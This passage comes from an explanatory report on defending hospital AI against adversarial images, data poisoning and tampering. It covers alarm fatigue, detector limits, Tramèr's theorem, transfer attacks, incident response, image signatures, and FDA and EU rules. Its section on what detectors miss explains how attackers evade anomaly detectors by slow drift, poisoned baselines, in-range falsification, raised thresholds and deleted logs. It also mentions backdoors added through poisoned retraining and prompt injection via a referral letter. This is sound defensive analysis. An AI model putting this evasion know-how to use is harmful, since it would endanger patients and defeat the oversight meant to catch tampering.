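A cluster of alerts may also come too late. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) describes a break-in at a US supercomputing centre in November 2021. The attacker got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. without triggering an alert. Two minutes later, the attacker began scanning other computers from the server, which generated 1,100 alerts over the next few hours. A typical computer there generated 0.14 in four hours, so the cluster was obvious, but an analyst didn't block the server until 7:11. The same attacker had set off five separate alerts about a month earlier, too few to attract attention.

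### How staff respond when most alarms are false

Hospitals already deal with many false alarms from bedside monitors. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a study by Lawless in which the staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded every alarm for a week. Of the 2,176 alarms, 1,481 were false and 576 resulted from something the staff were doing. Only 119, or 5.5%, led to a change in treatment. That share is still more than 170 times the 0.03% precision calculated above.

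Staff who hear too many such alarms can become slow to respond or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, nurses in intensive care respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore alarms or inappropriately turn them off. The FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

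*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed alarms. There were 396,011 alarms, about one every 30 seconds in the two busier departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff took longer when there were more alarms. The median rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity alarms, and for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity ones. Staff apparently prioritized the alarms they considered urgent, so the severity label on a tampering alarm could affect how quickly anyone looks at it.

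An image detector with 15 false alarms a day would go off much less often than a bedside monitor. The greater danger might be that staff come to expect every alarm to be false. Axelsson predicted that security staff would do so even if they had time to investigate every alarm. The prediction was based on studies of power stations, factories and ships, because no experiments with security staff existed at the time. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

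Security teams now work with far worse odds. Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million network alerts at the supercomputing centre over about four years. Even after the centre began blocking some threats automatically, a team of nine still had about 13,800 alerts a day to handle. In that later period, 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, or 0.01%, were linked to successful attacks, and nearly all of those seem to have come from the database break-in.

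The 0.01% figure makes the alerts look worse than they were, because at least another 27% came from real attacks that failed. About 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where the software correctly detected something that had a legitimate reason. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and studied the views of 21 in more depth. The participants confirmed that false alarms were very common but attributed most of them to benign triggers. Better detection alone wouldn't remove these, because the software would also need information about the legitimate reasons.

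People can also misjudge the alarms they do investigate. In a small user study, *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an assistant that points out the relevant details of a network alert. Without it, participants spent an average of 187 seconds on each alert and judged 84.6% of the real attacks correctly, but recognised none of the false alarms. With one version of the assistant, they recognised 53.8% of the false alarms and took 142 seconds per alert, but with another version they still recognised none.

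At 187 seconds each, checking the 3,000 false alarms per 100,000 images would take about 156 hours, though X-rays may be quicker or slower to check than network alerts.

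## What do the detectors miss?

Staff can count false alarms, but a hospital can learn about a missed attack only from tests or from what happens to patients. Missed attacks have six main causes. Researchers have tested the first, attacks of an unfamiliar kind, and part of the last, attacks on the detector itself. The other four follow from how an anomaly detector calculates its score, and the examples of them use invented numbers.

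### Attacks unlike those used in testing

A detector's detection rate applies only to the attacks used to test it. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* lists 11 detection methods for medical images, eight of which were tested against FGSM, PGD or both.

The noise test can miss changes confined to a small patch of pixels, as Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge. The test works because random noise swamps a faint pattern spread over the image. If an attacker instead changes one small patch by half the brightness range, noise at 3% of the range is only about one-seventeenth as strong as that change, so the patch survives and the model's diagnosis hardly changes. The researchers expect people to notice such patches easily on X-rays. But some hospitals use a model's answer to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, so a patient with a collapsed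 lung could wait hours before anyone looks at the image.

Detectors vary in how well they handle unfamiliar attacks. Kernel density did much worse on them, but the detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* still worked well on three collections of everyday photographs. A hospital can't tell from its detector's results on familiar attacks whether the detector will also work on unfamiliar ones.

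### False data within the normal range

Suppose a blood test shows that a patient's potassium is 6.8 millimoles per litre, high enough to stop the heart. An attacker changes the result to 4.2 before it reaches a model that predicts deterioration. If the hospital's results average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores are

$$\frac{|6.8 - 4.2|}{0.5} = 5.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|4.2 - 4.2|}{0.5} = 0$$

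With a threshold of 3, the detector would flag the true result and miss the false one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because no result can score below zero.

The patient's other data might reveal the change. For example, the previous potassium result may have been 6.5, or the heart tracing may show signs of high potassium. But dialysis can lower potassium within hours, so a sudden fall doesn't prove tampering. An attacker who can change one result may also be able to change the earlier ones.

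Erased tumours cause the same problem in scans, because healthy-looking lung is normal.

### A baseline learned after the attack began

In an earlier example, an infusion pump normally sent 2 megabytes an hour, and an hour with 50 megabytes scored 480. Now suppose malware was already on the pump when the hospital installed the detector, and sent 50 megabytes an hour for three hours of every day. The detector would learn an average of 8 megabytes and a standard deviation of 15.9, so an hour with 50 megabytes would score

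$$\frac{50 - 8}{15.9} \approx 2.6$$

That is below a threshold of 3, so the malware could continue without an alarm.

A detector that used the median would still treat 2 megabytes as normal, because the malware was active for fewer than half of the hours. Comparing the pump with identical pumps on other wards could also reveal the problem, unless they were infected too. Neither method helps if the attacker was active most of the time and on every pump. An attack could well be under way before the hospital starts learning a baseline and continue unnoticed until it finishes. Learning the baseline might take only a few weeks, while Abtahi and colleagues estimated that data poisoning commonly takes 6 to 12 months to detect.

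### Change too slow to stand out

A detector that keeps updating its baseline to adjust for harmless changes can also adjust to an attack.

A detector that compares new data with recent data can miss slow tampering. Suppose a clinic's insulin-dosing program receives glucose readings through a server. An attacker on that server raises every reading by 0.5 mg/dL on the first day, 1.0 on the second, and so on. The detector compares each day's average reading with the average of the previous 30 days. After 30 days, the attack causes a constant gap of 0.5 × 15.5, or about 8 mg/dL, between the two averages. If the clinic's daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, that gap is less than one standard deviation. By day 100, the readings are 50 mg/dL too high, and the program may recommend too much insulin, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

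If the detector compared each day with a fixed period before the attack, the gap would reach three standard deviations after 60 days. But a fixed baseline would also raise alarms when the clinic's patients gradually became older or sicker. A worn sensor could produce the same slow rise, so an alarm would only be a reason to check the meters against a laboratory test.

### Patient groups too small for a reliable baseline

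Suppose a hospital X-rays 25 children with cystic fibrosis each year, and its model normally flags 12% of their images, or three. An attacker then hides the disease in every image that the model would have flagged. The number of flags falls to zero, but even without an attack, chance would produce a year with no flags about 4% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.12)^{25} \approx 0.04$$

Drift tests miss a single falsified result in a large group, and in a group this small they can miss all of them.

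The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the 12% exactly. If that figure came from only one earlier year, with three flags among 25 images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The hospital could compare these children with all its other young patients instead. But cystic fibrosis changes how the lungs look, so an image detector might raise alarms for many of them, and staff might start to dismiss those alarms. Watson and Al Moubayed's detectors had a similar problem with enlarged hearts.

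### Attacks on the detector or its logs

An intruder who controls the detector's computer can raise the threshold. In the earlier noise-test example, raising it from 0.10 to 0.90 would hide the attacked X-ray whose probability of pneumonia jumped by 0.77. Staff would see the same empty list as in a month without attacks.

Deleting the logs makes it harder to find other affected patients after a surgeon discovers that one patient's scan was false, because the hospital needs records of who changed which files. One-way links, like those proposed for the CT-command detector, don't stop someone with the administrator's password.

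Many detectors are also neural networks, so an altered image can mislead the detector as well as the diagnostic model. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that good results on unaltered images didn't make a detector more robust to attack. Several detectors that looked near-perfect at first were much less effective against attackers who knew a detector was in use and adapted their attacks to it.

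### Tramèr's theorem

Detecting an altered image and diagnosing it correctly are closely linked tasks, even though detection seems easier. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size $e$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$.

In the theorem, "detector" means the diagnostic model and its alarm together, which either diagnose an image or reject it. The detector is robust for an X-ray $x$ if it diagnoses $x$ correctly and never gives a wrong diagnosis for any image within distance $e$ of $x$. It may reject those altered images but not $x$ itself, because otherwise a detector that rejected every image would count as robust.

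Suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most $e/2$, which gives the image $\hat{x}$. The new classifier sees only $\hat{x}$ and works like this:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its diagnosis.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the diagnosis for that image.

The search must succeed, because the original X-ray $x$ lies within $e/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but its distance from the original can't be more than the two steps combined:

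$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2} = e$$

The detector never gives a wrong diagnosis within distance $e$ of $x$, so the diagnosis for $x'$ must be right.

For example, if the original X-ray is at 0 on a number line and $e$ is 8, the attacker can move it to 4 at most. A search within 4 of that point covers everything from 0 to 8, so it includes the original and stays within the range where every accepted answer is correct.

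Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each digit three times, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. A 224-by-224 greyscale image has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel's brightness can change by up to four steps in either direction, it has nine possible values, which gives $9^{50{,}176}$ images to check, a number with almost 48,000 digits. A program could look for shortcuts, but a neural network's outputs don't follow a simple enough pattern to guarantee that the program would find an accepted image.

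### Twelve of 14 published claims look too good

The theorem is still a useful check on published results. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the developers have made a breakthrough in classification or the results don't hold for all attacks.

Tramèr thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that the implied classifier owes its strength to its enormous computing time. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on attacked images can already classify all of those images correctly, but they do much worse on new ones. This suggests that they need more data, and the implied classifier uses no more training data than the detector did.

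Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and estimated the robust accuracy that each one's results implied:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 100\% - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and made ordinary errors on 5% of images. These rates add up to 44%, so its implied robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best known classifier reached only 10% against changes half as large.

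For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than the best known one, often by a wide margin. The 12 include the original versions of three measures that researchers later applied to medical images:

| Measure | Test images | Implied robust accuracy | Best known classifier, at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 photographs | 81% | 59% |
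| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 photographs | 43% | 36% |

The implausible results arose mainly because most developers tested only a few fixed attacks. Some also tested informed attackers, but probably not strong enough ones. One paper claimed that its detector caught most changes to images of handwritten digits, even when the changes were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. A change that large could turn one digit into an ordinary image of another, with no sign of tampering to detect.

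Detectors with a mathematical guarantee show no such discrepancy. One such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. The best comparable classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 steps, which is almost exactly what we would expect from the theorem.

The same calculation works for the noise test, which is newer than Tramèr's paper. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a ResNet50V2 model that made errors on 6% of chest X-rays. They tested FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks limited to changes of about 1% of the brightness range. In the worst result, the test missed 1.2% of attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of 89.6%. If they held for every possible change within the 1% limit, the slow classifier would be right on about 90% of X-rays after any change of up to 0.5%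 of the range. Ma and colleagues pushed a different chest X-ray model's accuracy below 1% with changes of only about 0.4%. Eight rounds of random noise are very unlikely to provide that much protection, so the published rates probably apply only to attacks like those tested.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible or that any particular detector fails. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a robust classifier can be turned into a slow detector that is robust to changes twice as large, so progress on either task would be progress on both.

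The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of change. It requires a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't meet that condition.

Most importantly for a hospital, a detector can still catch attackers who download a standard attack program and run it without considering detectors. Most published tests simulate a similar attacker. If the hospital's images resemble the test images, the noise test's average detection rate of 94.8% is a reasonable first estimate of how often it would catch these attacks.

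### Do attackers have access to the model?

Defenders often reply that researchers assume attackers have too much access. Many tests give the attacker the model's weights, which a manufacturer normally keeps secret. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 15.5% of them at healthcare companies. In 75.5% of cases, outsiders had no access to the model. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to attacks that need both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, while 34.6% described one open to attacks that need only the ability to submit inputs.

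The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. Most of the query-based attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed at least 100. Over a third of the respondents allowed no queries and about 16% allowed fewer than 100, but another 16% set no limit.

These figures support the defenders, but they cover only what companies allow outsiders to do, not what employees or intruders can do. In a hospital, an attacker who can alter X-rays has usually broken into the network already, and the model's weights may be on a computer in the same building.

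Even without the weights, an attacker can use a substitute model to prepare altered images that may also fool the real one. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* tested this on a model that classifies retinal photographs. The table shows its accuracy when no pixel changed by more than 4 brightness steps out of 255. The last column is for a model that had adversarial training, which means it learned from attacked images with the correct labels.

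| What the attacker had | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| A substitute model only | 27.9% | 56.7% |
| Answers from the real model | 0.0% | 52.9% |

Giving the attacker less access weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Adversarial training helped much more, though it reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12.5 percentage points. *RobustBlack* (2024) found a similar contrast on everyday images, where one limited-access attack succeeded up to 81% of the time against an ordinary network but at most 13% against a highly robust one.

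*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent medical test, in which the researchers attacked seven networks using four collections of medical images. For the four conventional image networks, the average success rate on chest X-rays fell from 79.6% when the attacker had full access to the network to 52.8% when the attacker had only a substitute. These figures are less informative than they look because the researchers hadn't trained the networks on the medical tasks, so a changed answer wasn't a changed diagnosis. The averages also include attacks that changed the images visibly.

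All three of these tests attacked classifiers rather than detectors. The best recent evidence on detectors comes from a study of fake faces. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors and used each one to design attacks on the others. They altered 2,000 fake images with two attack methods, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and counted how often a detector that had caught a fake accepted the altered version as real.

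Mamede and colleagues found a success rate of 64.5% when they counted an attack as successful if any of many substitutes worked with either method. With a single substitute, the average rate was 7.2% for one method and 19.5% for the other, which seems to support the defenders' reply. They had excluded substitutes with the same network design as the target or with all of its fake training images. The 64.5% figure is an upper limit for these substitutes and methods, since a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which version would work. An attacker who could try several versions and see the results would get closer to it.

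Substitutes worked better when they had more in common with the target. Under one attack method, using the same network design raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points. Under the other, the same kind of initial training raised it by about 21 points, and the same training data by about 19. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a hospital less if the detector's developer started from a popular public network and trained it on a public collection of scans.

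## How should a hospital use a detector and act on an alarm?

Detectors raise many false alarms and miss some attacks, so a hospital must decide in advance what staff will do when an alarm goes off and which other protections it needs.

### One alarm on a chest X-ray

A man with sudden chest pain has an X-ray. The model gives a 4% probability of pneumothorax, which puts his image near the bottom of the radiologist's list. In the noise test, the probability jumps to 85%, which raises an alarm. The procedure below is one workable way to respond to the alarm, not an official standard.

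The alarm should go to the radiologist on duty and to the engineer on call for imaging systems. The radiologist can help the patient within minutes but probably can't interpret server logs, while the engineer can read the logs but not the X-ray. The Norwegian Directorate of Health similarly advises that technical, clinical and safety staff monitor AI together.

After an alarm, the software should move the X-ray to the top of the radiologist's list, because an attacker may have lowered the score to delay the diagnosis. The radiologist should read the image without seeing the model's answer. Someone may also have erased signs of disease from the image, so a doctor should examine the patient, perhaps with ultrasound, which can show a collapsed lung. A second X-ray on another machine adds about as much radiation as a few days of natural background. A repeat CT scan adds far more, so staff might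 first look for an untouched copy of the original. If the patient is getting worse, doctors should treat him without waiting for these checks.

Meanwhile, the engineer saves the evidence:

- the image file exactly as the model received it, since an exported copy may be compressed;
- the model's answer, the detector's score and threshold, and the version of each program;
- the logs from the X-ray workstation, the PACS, the network and the model's server;
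- the contents of the server's memory.

The engineer should copy the memory before anyone restarts the server. If an attacker changed the model's weights only in memory, a restart would restore the correct weights and destroy the evidence. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's current guidance for manufacturers, recommends designing devices to store security logs off the device. That way, an intruder who takes over the device can't erase the only copy.

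The engineer can then look for the cause.

| Check | Suggests an attack | Suggests a fault | Suggests a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's copy of the image with the X-ray machine's copy | Pixels differ for no known reason | Part of the image is missing or garbled | Only the format or compression differs |
| Run the detector on the machine's other images from that day | Only certain patients' images raise alarms | The same defect appears in every image | Alarms began with a recorded update |
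| Run a clean copy of the model on the same file | The answer differs, and nobody approved a change | The answer differs, and the server logged memory errors | The answer differs because the server has a newer, approved version |
| Read the access logs | An unfamiliar account replaced the file | A transfer failed halfway | A technician corrected the patient's details |

None of these checks is conclusive. If malware changed the image before the workstation saved it, all the copies will match. An attack on every image can look like the effect of a faulty X-ray panel. An intruder can also attack during planned maintenance, so staff should confirm that the installed software is a version the manufacturer released.

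A hospital with 15 false alarms a day can't do all of this every time. Software could compare the copies, and staff could close most alarms if the copies match and the radiologist agrees with the model. They should record an alarm without a known cause as "unexplained" instead of "false", especially if the detector learns from their decisions. In his Help Net Security interview, Preuveneers warns that a detector nobody trusts is worse than none, which is another reason to keep the routine checks short.

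If the evidence suggests an attack, it may have affected other patients besides the man with chest pain. The engineer should search the logs for every file that the same account changed. If there are 340, radiologists need to review all of them, including images of patients who have gone home.

### Should an alarm block the AI result?

When a detector raises an alarm, the hospital can block the model's answer so that staff don't see it, or flag it so that they see it with a warning. If the alarm is false, blocking withholds a correct answer that might have helped the patient. If the alarm is real, flagging leaves a false answer on the screen, and a busy doctor may act on it despite the warning.

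The better choice depends on how many alarms are false. Let $A$ be the harm when staff act on a falsified answer, $B$ the average harm when they lose a genuine one, and $q$ the chance that they heed a warning. For each real alarm there are $n$ false ones. Flagging then causes an expected harm of $(1-q)A$ per real alarm, and blocking causes $nB$. Blocking is better if

$$\frac{A}{B} > \frac{n}{1-q}$$

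Suppose the model's genuine answers change the care of one patient in 200, and losing one of those answers does as much harm as acting on a falsified one. On average, losing a genuine answer then does 1/200 as much harm as acting on a falsified one, so $A/B$ is 200. Suppose also that staff heed half of all warnings.

| Assumed share of images attacked | False alarms per real alarm | Blocking is better if $A/B$ exceeds | Better choice when $A/B$ is 200 |
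|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 3,200 | 6,400 | Flag |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 32 | 64 | Block |

With these numbers, a hospital should normally flag results, and start blocking them once investigators have confirmed an attack that may affect other patients. The calculation leaves out the harm done when a warning makes a doctor distrust a correct answer. Including that harm would make flagging somewhat less attractive.

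A hospital can also hide the model's suspicious answer until the radiologist has recorded an independent reading, and then show it with a warning. This adds little work where a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. If the model's score sets the order of the reading list, a blocked X-ray needs a safe place in it, because software that treats a missing score as zero would put the patient at the bottom.

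The choice is harder for a device that acts without waiting for a person. A warning from an insulin pump may go unread at night, but stopping the insulin can also be dangerous. It might be safer for the pump to return to a dose that a doctor set in advance and sound an alarm. Briefly holding an instruction for a CT scanner to use 100 times the normal radiation does little harm compared with carrying it out. The FDA guidance advises manufacturers to weigh benefits and risks when deciding whether a security event should change how a device works, but it gives no general rule for such cases.

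Clinicians also need a way to override a block in an emergency. Hospitals already use what Preuveneers calls "break-glass" access to patient records, which is granted first and checked afterwards. A doctor could release a blocked result in the same way, and the system would log who released it and why.

### What signatures on images can show

A digital signature shows with near certainty whether an image file has changed since the scanner signed it. It works in four steps:

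1. The scanner calculates a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel changes.
2. The scanner signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside it.
3. The viewing software calculates the hash of the file it received.
4. The software uses the scanner's public key to check that this hash matches the signed one.

If someone erases a tumour from a scan in the PACS, the altered scan fails the signature check, because the attacker can't sign it without the private key. Unlike an anomaly detector, this check can catch a perfectly realistic forgery, and it works equally well however rare attacks are.

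The signature doesn't show that the image was accurate when the scanner signed it. Malware on the workstation could erase a tumour before the image is signed, and the software would then sign the forgery. The FDA guidance states that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not its validity. An attacker could also replace today's scan with a genuine one from last year, whose signature is still valid. To catch this, the software has to check that the signed date and patient details match the examination the doctor ordered.

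Ordinary work, such as compressing an image or correcting a misspelt name, can also invalidate a signature because it changes the file. The program that makes the change therefore has to add its own signature, and the hospital has to decide which programs to trust. If the viewer opens unsigned images without a warning, an attacker can get around the check by removing the signature. But if the viewer rejects all unsigned images, doctors may be unable to see older scans or scans from other hospitals.

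The DICOM standard includes a way to sign images, but signatures help only if the scanner creates them and the receiving software checks them. A hospital can test this by altering one pixel in a signed test image and sending it through the usual route. At the hospital where Mirsky and colleagues altered scans in transit, the software apparently made no effective check. That was one hospital in 2019, so it is weak evidence about other hospitals.

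### Protecting the model, the network and the training data

The other protections also have limits.

| Protection | What it shows or prevents | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | Shows that the file matches the manufacturer's | A backdoor that was already in the manufacturer's file |
| Access control | Lets only certain accounts change files | An insider, or an intruder with a stolen password |
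| Network separation | Stops machines from connecting unless they need to | A forged scan from a machine that normally sends scans |
| Records of training data | Show which site supplied each image, and when | False images or labels from that site |

Many systems use cyclic redundancy checks to detect transmission errors, but the FDA guidance advises against relying on them for security because they don't protect against deliberate changes. An attacker can alter a file and adjust a few other bytes so that the check still gives the expected result. A cryptographic hash prevents this if the correct value comes from somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the value is stored next to the model file, whoever replaces the file can replace the value too.

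Even a file that the manufacturer signed can be the wrong one, because an attacker might reinstall an older version of a model that has a known flaw. The FDA guidance therefore recommends signing version numbers and refusing to go back to an older version unless safety requires it.

Access control has to fit the way hospitals work. Preuveneers notes that ward computers often stay logged in for a whole shift, so anyone who walks past can use them. The logs then show which account changed a file, but not who was at the keyboard. Accounts that can alter stored images or replace a model should therefore have stricter rules, such as a second login step, than accounts that can only view results.

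For devices the hospital can't update, Preuveneers recommends separate network zones in which each device can make only the connections it needs. Suppliers should get remote access only when necessary and for a limited time, and the hospital should record every session. He also suggests blocking USB ports. None of this would stop a hidden instruction in a referral letter, because the assistant is supposed to receive the letter.

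Records of training data are most useful after someone discovers an attack. If an intruder had access to one hospital's archive from March to June, the manufacturer can find the images that came from there in those months, remove them and retrain the model. An FDA draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers tell the agency which sites supplied their data, when they collected it and who labelled it. It also recommends testing a model on data from sites that didn't supply the training data. This could reveal that a model works only on images from certain hospitals, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

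### What US rules require

Most of the US rules apply to manufacturers. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to manufacturers who ask the FDA to authorise a "cyber device". The term means a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this to include a device whose only connection is a USB port.

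The manufacturer must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- provide updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- give the FDA a list of the software components in the device.

These duties begin when the manufacturer applies for authorisation. A hospital may still use an older model whose manufacturer never had to meet them.

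The rest of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, including its recommendations on logs and signatures, is advice. In the guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement. A manufacturer that ignores the advice still takes a risk, because the FDA may refuse to authorise a device it considers insecure. The guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect it from a new threat. The FDA would probably refuse to clear the software if the manufacturer couldn't provide adequate data.

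The guidance sets the same general security objectives for devices with and without AI, including authenticity, availability and timely updates. However, one of its examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity fits AI poorly. The example is an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity the same, but retraining a model on poisoned images could add a backdoor without changing any of these. The example may not be meant to cover retraining, but a manufacturer could read it that way.

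The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, deals more directly with attacks on models. It lists data poisoning and model theft among the threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA also says in the draft that manufacturers should monitor how their devices perform after sale, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in applications for devices similar to ones already on the market.

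The draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the coming fiscal year include finalising it and drafting advice on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had asked for comments on generative AI devices in August, including how to monitor them after sale. Reviewers seem to be applying some of the draft already. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in questions about the security of AI devices, including data poisoning, though this is the firm's impression from its clients' applications rather than a count.

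Hospitals have fewer duties under these rules. US law requires them to report to the manufacturer any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and to report deaths to the FDA as well. HIPAA's Security Rule requires them to respond to security incidents and document the outcome. Neither rule requires a hospital to install an anomaly detector.

When buying a model, a hospital can also use the FDA's guidance to manufacturers. The FDA suggests that the instructions for a device describe its network connections, how it responds to suspicious events, and where it stores its logs and in what format. If the hospital gets these details before signing the contract, it won't have to look for them during an attack.

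### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring detectors. Providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the manufacturers, must make those systems resilient to outsiders who try to change the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and similar attacks. The article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of detector or set a maximum false-alarm rate.

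A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed these duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements wouldn't apply directly, but the final text kept them under the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same 2028 date for AI built into regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes software for triaging emergency patients. Until these duties begin, medical AI still has to meet the security requirements in the EU's existing medical device law.

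According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems placed on the market before the deadline have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them, which could affect some public hospitals.

Hospitals that use high-risk AI have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for data poisoning, which is estimated to take 6 to 12 months to detect.

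If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. A single unexplained alarm would probably not trigger this duty, but a confirmed attack that could affect other patients might well do so. The hospital would then have to stop using the model altogether, so it needs enough staff to read X-rays without it.
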